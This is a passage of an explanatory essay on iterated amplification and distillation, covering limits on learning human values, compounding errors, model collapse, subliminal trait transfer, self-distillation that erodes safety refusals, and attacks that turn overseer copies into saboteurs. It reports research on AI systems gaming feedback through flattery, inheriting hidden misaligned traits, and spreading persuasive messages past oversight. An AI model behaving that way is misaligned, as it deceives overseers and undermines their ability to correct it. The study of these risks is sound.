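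Cao pairs the floor with an upper bound on error from PAC-Bayes, a branch of learning theory. The bound limits the gap between a system's error on its training data and its error in use, based on how much information about the data ends up in the system. Here too the new values behind each label matter, because they let the limit on that information grow in proportion to the number of labels. For a one-bit channel, the bound allows a gap of about 0.59 even with unlimited data, though real systems may have a smaller one.

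The paper more usefully splits what the system learns from its data into two parts. One part concerns V, and the channel limits it. The other concerns how people give feedback, such as a weakness for confident replies, and the channel does not limit it in the same way. Once a system has learned what it can about V, further training may teach it only the annotators' weaknesses. Cao suggests that this is how systems come to flatter users or earn high scores without doing the task well. The mathematics is consistent with this explanation but does not show that training works this way, and a system could learn the weaknesses first.

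### Opposite values, same behaviour

A learner that could predict everything H would ever do might still not know what H values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a learner that already knows how a person would act in every situation, so further observation would give it no bits. The learner must still split the behaviour into a *reward function*, which specifies what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes.

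Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable assumption about how the person turns preferences into choices. If H chooses the flat with the shorter school run, H may want the children to have more time and choose sensibly, may want them to have less and always do the opposite of what would achieve it, or may want nothing and take the second flat on every list. All three explanations predict the same choice. A learner with no further assumptions cannot limit its loss by being cautious either, because whatever policy it follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

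Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, does not help a learner distinguish what H wants from its exact opposite. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Putting a minus sign in front of both a sensible planner and a sensible reward function leaves the behaviour the same, because the two signs cancel, and adds only a few characters to the program.

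Some absurd explanations are probably even simpler than the sensible one. "H does whatever H does, and wants nothing" needs only a description of the behaviour. A sensible account also has to specify which of H's choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people really wanted would need the size of this effect for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their argument that sensible accounts are complex is informal, because nobody has a precise definition of "sensible".

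Asking H for an explanation is not logically guaranteed to solve the problem, because a statement such as "I wanted the children to have more time" is also behaviour, and a learner that models H as perverse enough can treat it as a lie. People's accounts of their own values also change with details such as question order. Yet people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which no amount of observation could supply. They see this as a reason to build such assumptions into the learner and do not consider the problem hopeless.

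A system that only copies H's answers doesn't need to separate what H wants from H's mistakes, since it reproduces both. The separation matters when the system is supposed to do better than H, or to act in situations where H has never acted. Later rounds of amplification require both. Christiano answers that the amplified human still judges what the system does in those rounds, so nobody has to extrapolate a reward function from old behaviour. This moves the difficulty to the amplified human's judgement, which can also contain mistakes.

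### What comparisons leave undetermined

A learner can infer more from a human judgement if it can assume something about how people choose. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make such assumptions and ask what a learner still couldn't determine from unlimited data. They represent values with a reward function that assigns a number to each step in a course of events, and they add up the numbers, giving later steps less weight. For each kind of data, they work out which changes to the reward function would leave the data unchanged. No learner can detect those changes from that data, but this does no harm if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same actions in the task at hand.

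One of their results looks paradoxical, because noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. It relies on a common model of human error, in which people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If option B is worth d more than option A, a person picks B with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Under the logistic model, the chance of preferring the better option is 73% when the difference in value, d, is 1 and 88% when d is 2. So if a parent prefers flat B to flat A 73% of the time, and flat C to flat A 88% of the time, C's advantage over A is twice B's. A parent who never makes a mistake always picks C over B and B over A, so the learner finds out only the order, however often it asks. It cannot predict whether this parent would take flat B for certain or gamble on an even chance of getting C or A.

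Skalse and colleagues prove that with noise of exactly this form, comparisons between short stretches of events determine the reward for every step that can occur. Comparisons between complete sequences of events determine slightly less. For example, the learner cannot tell whether the parent values arriving at a place or leaving the previous one, as long as the total rewards are the same.

These results hold only with unlimited data, including many judgements of each pair, whereas most comparisons in the dataset mentioned earlier had one judgement. The noise must also follow the formula. If people chose wrongly one time in five however close the options were, the frequency of their errors would contain no information about how strongly they preferred an option. The results are therefore an upper limit on what comparisons could reveal, and annotators' actual choices reveal much less.

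Perfect demonstrations leave the reward function more ambiguous than almost any other kind of data in the analysis, even though a written example contains many bits. They show which action was best at each point, but not how much better it was, or what the expert thinks of situations that a flawless expert never gets into. This ambiguity is harmless if the learner only has to do the same job in the same surroundings, because every reward function that fits the demonstrations then recommends the same actions, but it becomes dangerous when the surroundings change.

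Suppose a school bus is on time half the days and late the other half, and a parent decides whether to take it based on its average worth, say 5. One learner could explain the parent's decisions by valuing a punctual journey at 10 and a late one at 0. Another could value a punctual journey at −990 and a late one at 1,000, which also averages 5. Both learners would fit any number of these decisions equally well. If the timetable then changed so that the bus was always late, the first learner would value it at 0 and the second at 1,000.

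Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever an action has different effects in the new surroundings, and that the learner's estimate there could be any number. The theorem covers demonstrations and other data that depend only on such averages, and it assumes that an action's reward may vary with its outcome. It formalizes Armstrong's worry about systems that take on new tasks with new powers.

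One comparison between a punctual journey and a late one would expose the second learner's mistake, so a single bit on the right question can settle something that thousands of bits of demonstration leave open. Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two sources of data with different blind spots leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. But most of the sources they study have similar blind spots in a fixed environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments. In amplification, this would mean asking H about situations that the current system never meets but its successors might, and someone would have to know which situations those are.

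### Evaluators with mistaken beliefs

The comparisons so far assume that people know what they are comparing. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, drop this assumption. An evaluator who misunderstands what an AI system has done may give feedback that fits the evaluator's values but still misleads the learner. They propose that the learner model what the evaluator believed and use those beliefs to interpret the feedback.

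They use the example of code with a security hole that the evaluator does not notice. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the evaluator gives a rating of 5 to program A, which does its job but has a hidden hole. A naive learner concludes that a working program with a hole is worth 5, while a learner that knows the evaluator missed the hole concludes that this is the value of a working program without one. If the evaluator then gives a rating of 1 to program B, which does the same job but has an obvious hole, the second learner can work out that a hole lowers the rating by 4 points, so program A is worth 1. It now evaluates program A better than the evaluator did, using only the evaluator's values.

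Without program B in the data, the learner could not tell how much the hole matters, because program A would be rated 5 whether the hole took away nothing or a hundred points. Lang and Forré give the general condition for removing such ambiguity. Any change in values that leaves all the feedback unchanged must also leave the true worth of every outcome unchanged. If evaluators never notice a certain kind of harm anywhere, their feedback does not meet this condition, and even a perfect model of their beliefs will not reveal how much they mind that harm.

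This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the learner also uses outside knowledge about what the evaluator believed and how the evaluator reacts to visible holes. More ratings of program A would not help, because every evaluator who misses the hole makes the same mistake. Modelling evaluators' beliefs might therefore correct shared errors, which extra labels cannot fix.

This approach's weak point is the model of the evaluator's beliefs. If a learner wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw the hole in program A, it will again conclude that holes are harmless. Lang and Forré show that a model broader than the true one also works, provided it covers every combination of values and beliefs that the true model allows and itself leaves no ambiguity. They prove this mathematically but do not test it on real evaluators.

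Amplification helps here because much of what H believes about a hard question comes from the copies' answers. A record of those answers would show what H had read before making a judgement, though not what H had understood. In the 2018 implementation, the learner trained only on questions and final answers. Training it on the subanswers too would let it pick up, for example, that nobody had told H about the lorries.

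## What happens to the loss over successive rounds?

A[1] learns from H, and A[2] learns from H working with copies of A[1]. If A[2] could find out about H's values only through A[1], the data processing inequality would apply again in every round:

I(V; A[1]) ≥ I(V; A[2]) ≥ I(V; A[3]) ≥ …

The human, H, takes part in every round and can restore information that earlier distillations lost. Without H's input after the first round, that information could not be recovered, and later rounds could only lose more. Whether the loss grows therefore depends on the kind of error each distillation makes and on how much of each system's training still comes from H.

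### Random errors

Suppose that a copy of A[n] gets one question in a hundred wrong and that H splits a task into ten such questions. If one wrong subanswer spoils the result, the amplified system fails with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%.

If A[n+1] learned to fail at the same rate and H again split a task into ten, the failure rate would be 63% after the next round and almost 100% after the one following. Christiano recognised this problem early, and he calls the repair *reliability amplification*. In its simplest form, H puts each question to three copies and takes the answer that at least two of them give. If the copies err independently, the error rate per question falls from 1% to

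3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%.

Ten questions answered this way go wrong about 0.3% of the time. The single copy that H started with failed 1% of the time, so the error would shrink from round to round. But H has to take the vote before errors build up across the questions. If H instead answers all ten questions and then takes a majority of three complete answers, the failure rate rises to 2.6% and keeps growing in later rounds.

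Christiano expects voting to work against chance failures. In *universality and security amplification*, he imagines many copies of himself working together, each of which wants to "watch the world burn" on one day in a million. Two copies would rarely want this on the same day, so he thinks a group could reduce the risk to one day in a billion.

Most interesting answers are harder to vote on than a number. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If each copy picks one at random, they almost never agree, so a vote cannot expose the bad answer and the error rate stays at 1%. He therefore wants the copies to discuss their proposals and then vote for every one they approve of. The discussion takes time away from the task, and it works only if the copies are about equally able, because a much cleverer bad copy could persuade the others.

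Distillation by approval needs less of this repair. If an overseer gives the wrong rating 1% of the time, an action's average rating changes only slightly, so training still steers the learner away from terrible actions. But if an overseer takes a terrible action 1% of the time, a learner that imitates the overseer will too. Christiano considered it plausible, though far from certain, that the gains in reliability would outpace the losses. If they did not, he thought cascading failures could well be fatal to the whole approach.

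### Errors that all the copies share

Voting helps only if the copies make different mistakes, but copies of one system are identical apart from some randomness in how they choose their words. If A[n] has wrongly learned that a certain street is quiet, three copies will repeat the mistake as confidently as one. Voting can even increase the error rate. If each copy gets a question wrong 90% of the time, a majority of three independent answers is wrong 97% of the time.

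lucarade's prediction that hidden errors multiply over the rounds concerns shared errors of this kind. How fast they grow depends mostly on their direction. Suppose that H values an hour of the children's time at 5 euros and that each distillation changes this figure by 2%. If the changes go up and down at random, they largely cancel, and after 100 rounds the figure will typically be within about 20% of H's. If every change goes up, the figure is 6.10 euros after ten rounds and 36 euros after a hundred.

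A vote among copies of A[100] would not reveal the problem, because they would all output 36 euros. H might miss it too, since A[100] differs from A[99] by only 2%. But anyone who compared A[100] with H's initial decisions would see it at once.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) draws the same distinction for models that train on the output of earlier models. It describes the models' parameters as taking a random walk away from the original, and finds that biased estimation speeds this up. A steady bias is therefore the main danger, and the learner's prior could be one source of it.

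### A chain that forgets its beginning

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied how a language changes when each generation learns it from the one before. Their learners start with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible language, and update it using Bayes' rule on what they hear. Each learner then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities and speaks it to the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, after enough generations, the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, whatever language the first speaker used.

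To see why, suppose a learner's language is a random draw from the prior. Its sentences then follow the pattern the next learner expects. If the next learner updates correctly, its choice of language, averaged over everything it might have heard, is again a random draw from the prior. So once a chain has reached the prior, it stays there. A chain that starts anywhere else moves towards the prior, because the first speaker's language enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every generation.

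The argument works equally well for values. In the following invented example, a family puts either time first or money first, and H puts time first. Every system starts out giving "time first" a probability of 0.2 and "money first" 0.8. A decision points to the value behind it 75% of the time. If A[1] sees H make one decision that points to time, its probability for "time first" rises to

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.43.

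If the decision points to money, the probability falls to 0.08. Since H's decision points to time three times in four, A[1] puts time first with probability 0.75 × 0.43 + 0.25 × 0.08, or about 0.34.

A[2] then learns from one decision by A[1], A[3] from one by A[2], and so on. The table compares this chain with two others in which H stays involved. It gives the probability that each system puts time first, as H does.

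| What each system after A[1] learns from | A[1] | A[2] | A[3] | A[10] | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision by its predecessor | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One decision by its predecessor and one new decision by H | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All of H's decisions so far, one per round | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.88 | Close to 1 |

When systems learn only from their predecessors, A[3] retains almost no information about H's value. If H had put money first, A[3] would still have put time first with probability 0.20. For an observer who considered the two values equally likely, A[1] would contain 0.03 bits about which one H holds, A[2] 0.001 bits and A[3] 0.00003 bits.

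One new decision by H in each round stops the decline but doesn't reverse it. The long-run figure of 0.33 is slightly below the 0.34 that a system would reach by learning from a single decision by H and ignoring its predecessor, because each system in this example treats its predecessor's decisions as if they were as reliable as H's, even though the predecessor usually has the wrong value.

Keeping H's decisions works much better, because evidence accumulates instead of resetting each round. After twenty rounds, the probability is about 0.98.

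### How much evidence does each round need?

Griffiths and Kalish's theorem holds however much each learner sees of its predecessor, but the more it sees, the slower the convergence. If each system in the example saw ten decisions by its predecessor instead of one, the probability would take ten rounds to fall to about 0.35. With a hundred decisions per round, H's value would typically survive for millions of rounds. Developers are unlikely to run that many, so the theorem is little cause for concern for a value that affects many observable decisions.

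A value that rarely affects decisions is less protected from loss. Someone may care a great deal about wheelchair access but make only one decision in a thousand that shows it, so even a large training set contains only a few relevant examples. If no decision distinguishes two values, as with the parents who both choose short drives for different reasons, A[1] is already at the prior after one round.

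The theorem also assumes that learners pick a hypothesis at random according to its probability. Griffiths and Kalish point out that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, can resemble picking the single most probable hypothesis. A chain of learners that do this can exaggerate the prior. For example, if two languages agree in half of all cases and speakers make a slip 5% of the time, their formulas give a language with a prior probability of 60% a final share of 60% when learners pick at random, but about 95% when learners always pick the most probable language. In the family example, a system that picked the most probable hypothesis after seeing one decision would always put money first, since even a decision pointing to time raises the probability of time coming first only to 0.43.

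Convergence to the prior does harm only if the prior is wrong. If the systems started out giving "time first" a probability of 0.95, the same process would correct most errors introduced along the way. There was little reason to expect such a prior from the untrained A[0] of the original scheme. A language model already trained on a vast amount of human writing may have a good prior for common values but a poor one for unusual values.

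### Where amplification falls in the table

Amplification shares features with every row of the table. H makes new decisions in each round, and developers can keep the old ones. But H also relies on the copies' answers, which can contain value judgements. If a copy reports that an area is "suitable for families", it has already weighed noise against rent and schools, and H sees only the conclusion. The more of these judgements H accepts, the closer the process comes to the chain in which each system learns only from its predecessor.

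The predictor of H's decisions in the 2018 experiment could either limit the loss or let it grow. Developers could train it on every decision H ever made, which would put the process in the last row. They could also let it replace H for many rounds, so that no new human decisions come in. Keeping old decisions also has limits, because H's early answers about flats may be little help in predicting how H would want a city rebuilt. A set of written principles that stays the same in every round would be another fixed reference.

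Real developers also have options that the learners in the theorem lack. They can test A[n+1] and discard it if it differs too much from H. They could also use teachers from different sources, since a chain in which each learner has several different teachers need not end exactly at the prior. Using several copies of A[n] doesn't help in this way, because they all learned the same thing. So the theorem is best understood as describing what happens if nobody intervenes.

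### Chains of people and language models

Griffiths and Kalish worked with the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky to test their prediction on people. They arranged 288 students in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw horizontal bars of different lengths and had to learn how tall a vertical bar should be for each one. After 50 examples with feedback, the student set the height for 50 bars without feedback, and these answers became the examples for the next student in the chain. In a quarter of the chains, the first student's examples paired longer horizontal bars with taller vertical ones. The other chains began with the opposite rule, a U-shaped relation or random pairs.

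Of the 32 chains, 28 ended with "the longer, the taller", the rule that earlier experiments had shown people learn most easily. Three ended with the opposite rule, and one never settled. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which relates such experiments to language models, the change took one to four generations. Fifty examples per generation were not enough to preserve even a simple rule when people strongly expected a different one. But the students could not ask questions, did not know that anyone would learn from them, and never saw the original examples again. The experiment reproduces the first row of the table, in which H disappears after the first round.

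*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses this effect by turning a language model's answers into the examples in its next prompt. Such a chain should end at the model's prior, so its last answers reflect the probabilities the model assigned before it was given any examples. The paper also warns that neural networks only approximate Bayesian learners, and that ignoring the difference could cause the chain to gradually lose the true data.

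The outcome also depends on whether the learners have to use what they learn. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites work by Kirby and colleagues, who found that artificial languages degenerate in chains where nobody needs to communicate, but become structured and stay expressive where people do. Amplification has some pressure of this kind, because H needs subanswers that fit together into a good answer. This pressure should protect facts about rents and distances better than it protects the weight H gives to quiet. An error about a rent may cause a visible contradiction, but a slightly wrong weight still produces a sensible recommendation.

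### Model collapse

When each model in a series trains on text or images produced by the one before it, the models gradually lose information about the original data. Researchers call this *model collapse*. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines "total collapse" as the point where the model has lost all information about the original distribution, with very little variety left in its language.

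Rare features can disappear even if no training step is biased. Suppose one of 100 decisions about flats depends on wheelchair access. A model learns how common each consideration is and produces 100 new decisions for its successor. The chance that none of them involves wheelchair access is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and a successor that never sees the consideration cannot pass it on. If many chains of models start from the same decisions, about 84% of them will have lost the consideration after ten rounds. In the rest it has usually become more common, so the average over all chains is still 1%, and a developer who looked only at that average would miss the loss.

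*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if developers keep the original data and add each model's output to it. The decision about wheelchair access then stays in the training set permanently. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one paper arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse, and another that finds collapse even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Some of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counts at least four phenomena that researchers call by that name, and its own result concerns whether errors grow without limit.

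A model can get worse even if its error doesn't grow without limit. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can fill the training set with so much synthetic data that the final model performs worse than one trained only on real data. It also describes an alternative in which developers add only new real data. The same contrast appears in the invented families, where systems that learn from all of H's decisions approach H's value, while systems that mix one human decision with one machine decision stay at 0.33.

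Studies of model collapse measure how well models reproduce data, so they provide little direct evidence about values. Amplification also differs from the training they examine because A[n+1] learns from H's considered answers, which should be better than anything A[n] would produce alone. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* leaves the effect of human filtering of generated data to future work. Filtering out bad examples cannot restore a consideration that no longer appears in any example, unless the person filtering remembers it.

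### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Information about H can thus fade while the systems' own traits survive. Cloud and colleagues reported an example, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any list that contains something other than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

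*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes model collapse, which develops over many generations without outside influence, from subliminal learning, which can transmit a trait that someone gave the teacher in a single distillation. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that a student could inherit misalignment from a misaligned teacher even if every training example were safe. According to the theory it discusses, when a student starts out very similar to its teacher, a training step that brings its numbers closer to the teacher's also tends to bring its other traits closer.

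It is unclear how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists and a version of the Qwen model. With Qwen's usual opening instruction, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from about 9% to 50% in the best case. Without that instruction at test time, the share was only 13%. The effect also depended on LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small addition to the model and leaves the rest unchanged. It was weak if the addition was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model.

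*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) says that the transfer succeeds mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. By contrast, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the two need not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Its experiments used base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, and in some experiments the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Both results may therefore be right for their own settings.

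The form of distillation determines how much of the teacher the student sees. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) points out that a teacher's full set of probabilities carries more information than the words it chooses. It also finds that the teacher determines the direction in which a student changes, while the data determine how far. Suppose that A[n+1] learns from long answers that copies of A[n] drafted and H approved. H's approval adds at most one bit per answer, while every word may contain a trace of A[n]. H reads for meaning and cannot notice these traces. If H wrote the final answers, or if A[n+1] wrote its own and received only ratings, A[n+1] would probably pick up fewer of A[n]'s traits.

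*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) warns that filters and behavioural tests can miss a trait that nobody thought to look for. It proposes using the same teacher to generate datasets for several different tasks, training a copy of the same base model on each, and comparing how the copies change. The tasks should teach the copies different skills, so a change that they all share may reflect a hidden trait of the teacher.

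### Safe answers, unsafe successors

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a value changing over repeated rounds of distillation. The experiment started with two language models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, each with 14 billion parameters, and 20 harmful requests that both models handled safely. In each step, the same model acted as teacher and student. The teacher received a request together with a short remark, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The student received only the request and learned to give the answer the teacher would have given. The updated model then served as both teacher and student in the next step.

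The remarks had no harmful content and did not make the original models more willing to help with harmful requests. But after repeated self-distillation with "Excellent", Phi-4 complied with 94% of 440 unsafe questions in a separate test, up from 26%, and Qwen3 complied with 97%, up from 31%. Their performance on mathematics and instruction following remained intact. When the remark was "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same.

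Abdel Sadek and colleagues then replaced the fixed remark with comments from a simulated user. This user had instructions to accept refusals and at first praised them, but Qwen3's compliance still rose to as much as 64%. The increase was greater for larger models. Compliance fell slightly in the smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest, with 32 billion.

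Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the remark slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, which seem to account for much of a model's tendency to refuse. Each step trains this small change into the model, and the next step adds another. This would be a real case of small errors that all go in the same direction, like the 2% increases in the value of the children's time. They describe the explanation as a hypothesis that needs more investigation.

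Their result does not mean that self-distillation generally makes models unsafe. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not have the effect, although harmless prompts that an algorithm had picked for the purpose did. For each setting, they report the most compliant version of the model that still wrote coherent answers, so the figures show how bad the problem can get, not what a typical run would produce. They tested only two model families.

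The experiment also had no counterpart to H, because no person combined the answers, corrected them or compared them with earlier ones. An overseer who read the training answers would have seen the refusals disappear, so this error was not hidden in the sense that worries lucarade. But a developer who checked only the first model, the first answers and the remarks would have found them all safe and missed the error.

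### What later systems would inherit

Later systems are likely to lose detail first, especially values that people rarely express. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares successive releases of the GPT, Qwen and Llama models and finds that their values cluster more tightly over time, most clearly between GPT-2 and GPT-5. This may not be the narrowing that the theory predicts, because the releases are not a chain of distillations, and developers deliberately trained the later ones to behave in certain ways. GPT-2's answers may also have been scattered because it had no stable values.

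Biases are more likely than details to persist, because every system that shares a prior adds to the same bias. They also become harder to correct. H can tell that A[1] undervalues quiet, because A[1] answers questions about single flats. When A[10] plans a housing estate, the same bias may affect a thousand small choices, and H reads only a summary of them written by copies that share the bias. Stopping at around the tenth system, as Armstrong suggests, would limit this growth but would not reduce a bias that was already large in A[1].

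More copies and more votes can reduce random errors, but they cannot remove an error that no overseer can see. The experiments and the worked chain suggest that a fixed comparison with something outside the chain, such as H's original decisions or a test that never changes, can remove such an error, but only if the comparison covers it. For example, nobody would have thought to test students for their favourite animal after training them on numbers from cat-loving teachers.

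Developers are beginning to let AI models take part in their own improvement, though not through amplification as Christiano described it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this an emerging paradigm and say self-distillation could be part of it because it needs no human supervision.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of what would happen if human control ended altogether. The model concerns competition rather than lost information. Being aligned puts a system at a competitive disadvantage, so if people treat all systems alike, aligned systems lose ground to those that pursue their own ends. They lose ground faster when there are more AI generations per human generation. The model is not evidence about any existing system, but the same ratio matters for learning. If AI systems shorten the time it takes to build a successor and people do not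 make decisions any faster, each new system will learn from fewer new human decisions than the one before.

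## Why narrow what the human overseer sees?

The losses described so far are accidental, as when H forgot to mention the lorries or had only two buttons to press. Christiano's scheme also includes a deliberate bottleneck. He wants each overseer to see very little, because an unrestricted overseer might read something that makes them work against the job.

### Attacks that spread

Christiano's *universality and security amplification* defines an *attack* as a sequence of messages that makes a cooperative agent stop cooperating. One example is a clever argument for sabotaging the project. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) adds blackmail and misleading philosophical arguments. Having copies of the agent vote doesn't prevent such attacks, because ten copies that read the same convincing argument will all become saboteurs.

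Corruption can also spread, because the copies read one another's answers. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of encountering an attack. In a tree of a million copies, the chance that at least one encounters it is 63%, and that copy can put the attack into its answer. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who is sceptical of such schemes, describes how this could happen without an attacker. A copy deep in the tree ignores its question, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives an argument. If the argument is persuasive, the copy above passes it on, whether or not it is true. In a very large tree, the messages that reach the top may simply be the ones that copies find hardest to resist passing on.

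Christiano's remedy is *security amplification*, combining overseers into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Suppose the simplest attack on a person has complexity k_A, and a group can split any question more complex than k₀ into simpler ones. If k₀ is below k_A, the group can keep splitting any question complex enough to contain an attack until the pieces are too simple to contain one. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on a person. A group made of such groups would be even harder to attack, and after enough repetitions nobody could construct a working attack.

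### Answering a question without reading it

The splitting procedure, called *meta-execution*, lets a copy handle a text by reference, without reading it. Suppose a landlord's long letter contains an attack somewhere among the details of a flat.

1. The top copy receives the question "Should the family rent the flat in [letter]?" It can pass [letter] on but cannot open it.
2. It asks another copy whether [letter] states a rent. That copy receives a list of nine paragraphs, also unopened, and sends each to a further copy with the same question.
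3. Those copies split paragraphs into sentences and sentences into words. At the bottom, a copy reads a word or two, such as "950 euros".
4. The answers travel back up in equally small pieces.

No copy reads the landlord's argument as an argument. Christiano proposed meta-execution in 2016 and later added a note that it could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

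### How small is small enough?

Christiano measures a question's complexity by its rarity. Imagine a well-meaning person who picks questions at random by any method they like, and let µ(Q) be the probability that they pick question Q. The complexity of Q in bits is

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q).

A question that comes up once in a thousand draws has a complexity of about 10 bits. Christiano supposes that half the time the person picks a question and then takes one of the N subquestions that arise in answering it. A subquestion's probability is then at least 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the questions it could have come from. If its parent accounts for less than 1/(2N) of that combined probability, the subquestion is more likely than the parent and so simpler.

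With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1 in 32, so each subquestion has to discard about 5 bits of information about the original question. A subquestion that reveals the whole original question would break this limit, but "When did it happen?" is well within it, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu or many other topics. The protection comes from this loss of information. Christiano is sure that this is not the right definition of complexity and hopes for a better one, but any replacement would presumably still rely on losing information.

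The pieces also have to be simple enough to test. A person who tries one question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, gets through about 200,000 a year, so 100 million questions would take one person 500 years. Christiano guesses that people who deliberately look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does, which would cut the time to between six months and 50 years. He feels "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack, and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same for numbers like 10³⁰. Even with the thousandfold speed-up, ten testers would need 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover 10³⁰ questions.

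A clean test of 100 million random questions also doesn't rule out rare attacks. Such a test has a 37% chance of missing an attack that turns up on average once in 100 million draws, and finding that attack with 99% probability takes about 460 million draws.

Saunders treats the two figures as sizes for the set of inputs that an overseer may see. An input from a set of 10⁸ equally likely ones holds about 27 bits, and one from a set of 10³⁰ holds about 100. He translates them roughly as follows:

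| Form of input | 10⁸ inputs, probably safe | 10³⁰ inputs, probably unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

For ordinary English, Saunders gives 10 to 38 words, assuming that context narrows each word to about six equally likely candidates. An overseer who sees a phrase without its surroundings has less context, so the shorter lengths are probably the better guide. Christiano's version is slightly less restrictive because he ranks questions by how often they come up, so a common eight-word sentence may be among the 10⁸ likeliest questions even though two words that nobody would put together are not. In either version, both ends of the range are one researcher's guesses, and he does not know where between them attacks would begin.

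### High and low bandwidth

An overseer with such a narrow view does a very different job from the H who compared two flats, and Saunders distinguishes between the two. A *high-bandwidth overseer* has between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much of the input as time allows, and above all needs to be trying to help. A *low-bandwidth overseer* is allowed to see only inputs from a small, fixed set, and this restriction covers both the original question and the answers returned by other copies.

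Developers could replace the low-bandwidth overseer with a lookup table by recording H's response to each of the 10⁸ inputs. They would then no longer need H. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a large number of copies of this table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

The table also shows that this bottleneck limits how much H sees at once more than how much information H can provide in total. If each reply were as short as the input, the table would hold at most 10⁸ × 27 bits, or about 330 megabytes. That is nearly ten thousand times the 35 kilobytes estimated earlier for a million comparisons. But each entry responds to only a fragment of a situation, so the table omits any preference that H has only on seeing the whole.

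Christiano considers the possibility of a table an advantage. If copies of the table could together reason as well as any group of people, the table would form a simple "core" of reasoning that researchers could examine and verify. He thinks that if amplification works well, there is about an even chance that it will use a core people understand rather than a messy one learned from humans.

Many people find amplification promising because the AI system would learn to reason as people do, with their common sense about what others want. Saunders points out that this applies only to high-bandwidth oversight. With low-bandwidth oversight, people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, including how to split tasks safely and how to approach philosophical questions, and the AI system would learn the result. Critics and supporters therefore need to say which version they mean, because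 the low-bandwidth version is more secure but does not have the same appeal.

### Knowledge that people cannot take apart

Wei Dai's main objection is that people have some knowledge they can use only when they see a whole task. A translator who has read thousands of French letters and their English versions has learned to translate, but cannot inspect this knowledge or divide it into parts. For example, "pas mal" literally means "not bad", but it can express anything from mild approval to real enthusiasm. A translator who reads the whole letter will usually sense which is meant. A copy of the translator who sees only those two words can ask other copies about the neighbouring sentences, but may not know what to ask, and none of the copies picks up the writer's tone.

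Christiano would still split the translation so that no translator sees an entire sentence, though he expects the quality to fall. After enough rounds, the system might not know French at all and might only recommend a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries. He argues that this could be acceptable if the system learns to use outside sources, such as human translators, well. It would still have to weigh the value of what they offer against the risk that they mislead it, but this problem would no longer be part of its training.

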